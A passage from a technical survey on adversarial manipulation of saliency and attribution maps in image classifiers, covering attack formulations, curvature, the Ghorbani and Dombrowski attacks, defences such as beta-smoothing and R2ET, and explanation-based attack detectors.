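maximise D(A(x), A(x + δ))
subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε
and x + δ keeps the predicted class of x

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, state the problem this way. Swapping the objective and the first constraint gives the minimum-norm version:

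minimise ‖δ‖₂
subject to D(A(x), A(x + δ)) ≥ τ
and x + δ keeps the predicted class of x

For images, both versions also need the box constraint. An ordinary attack either changes the label or doesn't, but here someone has to choose a distance D between maps and a threshold τ at which two maps count as different explanations.

### Three distances between maps

Researchers commonly use three:

- the L2 distance between the two maps
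- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the features and is 1 when the order is the same
- the top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scoring features that stay in the top k

Take a map of four features, (0.40, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18), and three altered versions of it:

| Altered map | L2 distance | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.20, 0.22, 0.18) | 0.028 | 0.8 | 50% |
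| (0.22, 0.40, 0.18, 0.20) | 0.256 | 0.6 | 100% |
| (0.70, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08) | 0.346 | 1 | 100% |

The first map has changed most by top-2 overlap, the second by rank correlation and the third by L2 distance.

Chen and colleagues argue for measuring top-k overlap because people usually look at only a few top features. They compared an attack that maximises the L2 distance between maps with one designed to push the top features down the ranking. On a network with ordinary training for ADHD, a graph dataset, 81.1% of the top 50 features stayed in the top 50 under the first attack, but only 45.5% did under the second. On CIFAR-10 the two results were close, at 68.3% and 66.5%. Testing a ranking with an attack that maximises L2 distance can therefore overstate its stability, just as testing a classifier with a weak attack can overstate its robustness.

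### Why curvature matters

The simplest attribution map is the gradient. In the linear example, the gradient of the margin is (3, 4) everywhere, so changing the input doesn't change the map. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general and conclude that the attack needs some non-linearity.

They say that putting a softmax after the weights is enough to change the explanation. In the linear example, the gradient of the first class's probability p is p(1 − p)(3, 4), which grows from (0.31, 0.42) at the original input to (0.75, 1) at the boundary. But they also rescale every map so that its entries add up to 1, which gives (3/7, 4/7) in both places. The relative importance of the features can change only if the boundary is curved.

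In the curved example, the margin is x₂ − 2x₁² and its gradient is (−4x₁, 1). At the input (0.25, 0.625) the map is (−1, 1). Changing x₁ by 0.1 in either direction changes the first entry by 0.4, so for τ = 0.4 under the L2 distance, the smallest change has length 0.1. Changing the decision takes a change of length 0.280. If the attack must also keep the margin at exactly 0.5, x₂ must change too, and the smallest change becomes (−0.1, −0.08), with length 0.128.

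The ranking is even easier to change here. The two entries have the same absolute size, so an arbitrarily small step to the left or right determines which feature comes first.

For small changes, a general estimate resembles the one for the decision boundary. A change δ to the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. If H stretches a change by at most a factor of s, moving the map by τ takes a change of length about τ/s, which is 0.4/4 = 0.1 in the curved example. In the linear example s is zero, so no change moves the map.

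### When the second derivatives are zero

An attack searches for such a change by following the slope of D(A(x), A(x + δ)). That slope depends on the network's second derivatives, because A is already a gradient. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The map stays constant within each linear piece and jumps when the input crosses into another. An attack that relies on the slope therefore never leaves its starting point, as with the rounding defence in the linear example.

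*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains these jumps the same way, but adds that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. That can't be true for the gradient of a single network, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and so finitely many gradients.

The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus during the search:

softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(βz)) / β

The parameter β controls how sharply the function bends. A high β approximates ReLU closely, but the second derivative is large only very near zero. At z = 0.1, the second derivative is about 2 for β = 10 and 0.005 for β = 100. A lower β gives the attack a usable second derivative over a wider range of inputs, but approximates ReLU less accurately. Once the search ends, the attacker tests the altered image on the original ReLU network, because the explanation map may change on the smooth copy without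 changing on the original.

### The first attacks on attribution maps

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network, on 512 images that it classified correctly. They took 300 steps along the sign of the gradient, keeping each altered image within an L∞ distance of ε from the original. One version lowered the importance scores of the k most important pixels, another moved the importance map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. They kept only images whose predicted label hadn't changed.

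With ε = 8, the third version moved the highlighted area in a picture of a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck. The other two versions reduced rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap far more than random noise did. Integrated gradients was more robust than plain gradients or DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.

Random noise of the same size left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place on average but didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so top-k overlap can exaggerate how different two maps look. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change best.

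The budget was also large by the standards of this report. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8 levels out of 255 gives an L2 norm of about 12, whereas minimum-norm attacks change the prediction of ordinary ImageNet networks at distances below 0.5. The experiment shows that maps can move without a visible change to the image, but it did not measure the smallest change that would move them.

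They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training images that affected it most. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal, which was to make the map match one chosen in advance. For a target map Aₜ and network output f, they minimised

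‖A(x + δ) − Aₜ‖² + γ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output for every class roughly constant. The constant γ balances them, like c in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The objective does not penalise the length of δ, although a small change is one of the paper's stated requirements.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, with 100 images for each method. The target explanation map came from a second, randomly chosen image, so a picture of a dog could end up with the explanation of a cat. After a few thousand optimization steps, the maps closely resembled their targets and the images still looked like the originals. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Tests on three other network architectures and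 on the CIFAR-10 dataset gave comparable results.

### Is the explanation at fault?

A gradient map shows how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel at one exact input. An attack changes the input, so the map then shows the sensitivity at the new input. In the curved example, (−1, 1) and (−1.4, 1) are the correct gradients at x₁ = 0.25 and x₁ = 0.35. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the saliency method works correctly at both inputs, and say that the maps differ because the network is fragile.

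Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, conclude that these attacks test the network when they are supposed to test the attribution method. The network can process two inputs very differently even when their pixels are close. For one image, it misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value, and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06. They propose comparing attribution maps only between inputs that are close in L2 distance and have similar logits for the predicted class. They generate such inputs with a separate network trained for each image, then average the L2 distance between the maps.

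That is a fairer way to compare attribution methods, but it is an average, so it can't bound the worst case. Differences in output also don't explain everything. Dombrowski and colleagues held the whole output nearly constant and could still choose the map, and in the curved example, holding the margin fixed only raised the smallest change from 0.1 to 0.128.

The reply shows that the gradient method is not in error, but it doesn't help the doctor, who wants to know which area of the tissue mattered, not the slope at one exact set of pixel values. If that slope is completely different a short distance away, the map is correct but doesn't answer the doctor's question. Stability is not enough either, because a method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable and useless.

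### Making the map harder to move

Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair the explanation method or the model. Dombrowski and colleagues began with the explanation. They considered the surface of inputs on which the predicted class has the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so the map can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. For a softplus network, they proved that the gradient, scaled to length 1, changes between two points on the surface by at most

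βC × (distance between the points along the surface)

where C depends on the network's weights. A small β therefore limits how far the map can move. The bound doesn't translate directly into an L2 radius, because two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along a folded surface.

Their defence, β-smoothing, computes the explanation on a copy of the classifier that has softplus units, with a β of about 1, in place of ReLUs, without changing the classifier's predictions. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps had much less effect. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, worked about as well but typically needs 10 to 50 times as many passes. The drawback of β-smoothing is that the map describes the smooth copy rather than the ReLU network that makes the decision.

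Other defences change the model. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, list three later proposals from Dombrowski and colleagues: penalising large weights, training with smooth activations, and penalising curvature. Chen and colleagues argue that low curvature alone doesn't protect a ranking, because two features with nearly equal scores can still swap places. Their method, R2ET, also widens the gap between the top k features and the rest. The table gives the percentage of top features that stay in the top k under their ranking attack:

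| Training | Bank records (k = 8) | MNIST (k = 50) | CIFAR-10 (k = 50) | ADHD graphs (k = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus units | 95.4 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Estimated curvature penalty | 78.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Wider gaps only | 100.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| Wider gaps and curvature penalty (R2ET) | 80.4 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial training | 80.0 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |

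No method does best on every dataset. R2ET does well on MNIST and the graph data, but slightly worse than ordinary training on the bank records, where it gets a perfect score without its curvature penalty. Adversarial training does poorly, perhaps because Chen and colleagues used a fast version with a single attack step. Every figure is an upper bound on the true overlap, since a stronger attack might displace more features.

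Chen and colleagues also tried training on the gap between two features' scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient, a ratio that closely resembles DeepFool's distance estimate. It estimates how far the input must move before the two features swap places, which is the minimum-norm problem for a ranking. Training hardly converged because the ratio has second derivatives in its denominator.

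A guarantee requires a limit on how fast the map can change. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives such limits for methods that remove features and measure how the output changes, including SHAP and LIME. The simplest such method, leave-one-out, scores a feature by how much the output drops when a baseline value replaces it. In the linear example with a baseline of zero, the scores at (0.8, 0.9) are 2.4 and 3.6. Unlike the gradient, these scores change with the input. The smallest input change that moves the map by 0.4 is raising x₂ by 0.1.

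Each score is a difference between two outputs, and each output changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. A score can therefore change by at most 10 per unit, and the map of two scores by at most 10√2, or about 14.1. So no change to the input shorter than 0.4/14.1 = 0.028 can move the map by 0.4. This bound is loose, since the true minimum is 0.1. With n features, the map can change by at most 2√n times the limit for a single output, so the bound is even looser for images. Lin and colleagues also show experimentally that lowering the model's rate of change makes these attributions more stable.

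More recently, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce stable attributions with almost no extra computation, and they link this to curvature. They also report that the gains often don't carry over to explanations based on attention weights, which a transformer uses to combine parts of its input. They trace this to the softmax that normalises those weights, and a different form of attention restored the gains. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region, and that earlier methods seldom trained for both stability and agreement with human annotations.

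An input distance also doesn't measure how far an attacker who controls the model can move an explanation. Mishra and colleagues describe how a company under audit could present a model that is about as accurate as the original but whose explanations hide its bias. An attacker can also train a model so that the search for a counterfactual ends in different local minima for two loan applicants with almost the same income, and one of them gets much more demanding advice.

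### Detecting attacks from unusual explanations

If an adversarial change also disturbs the explanation, a defender can look for unusual explanations. The defender doesn't have the original image, so they can't measure how far the attack moved the explanation map. They have to compare the map with those of ordinary images that received the same label.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, trained one autoencoder per class on the gradient maps of ordinary MNIST images. They treated a badly reproduced map as a sign of an attack. For L∞ changes of 0.1, the average AUC was 0.958 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.994 for projected gradient descent. Smaller changes were harder to detect. They didn't test Carlini and Wagner's attack, which often makes changes with a smaller L2 norm on MNIST. An L∞ change of 0.1 can have an L2 norm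 of up to 2.8, about twice the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs for an untargeted error.

Two other detectors were tested against Carlini and Wagner's attack. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the units in the network's second-to-last layer and trained a detector on them. The detector's AUC was about 0.97 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 over a mix of attacks, and it also worked on types of attack absent from its training data.

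*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined several explanation methods. It used a separate detector for each method and class, and flagged an image if any of the relevant detectors did. The paper tested six attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's L0, L2 and L∞ versions, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. In every test, ExAD detected more than 98% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.1% of ordinary ones.

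Those rates apply to attackers who don't know about the detector. If a small change can move an attribution map almost anywhere, as the attacks on these maps suggest, an attacker who does know can try to cause an error and give it a normal-looking explanation at the same time. Vardhan and colleagues tested this against one explanation method at a time. Detection became less reliable, but the combination of methods still caught most of the images. Attacks on one method carried over better to similar methods than to different ones, which supports using a varied set. Fooling all the methods at once was considerably harder, at least with the attacks they tried.

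A minimum-norm attack can also test such a detector. Fooling the detector requires a normal-looking explanation, so the smallest change that fools both the classifier and the detector is at least as large as the smallest change that fools the classifier alone. The difference in size is the robustness that the detector adds, which a detection rate against attacks that ignore the detector doesn't measure.
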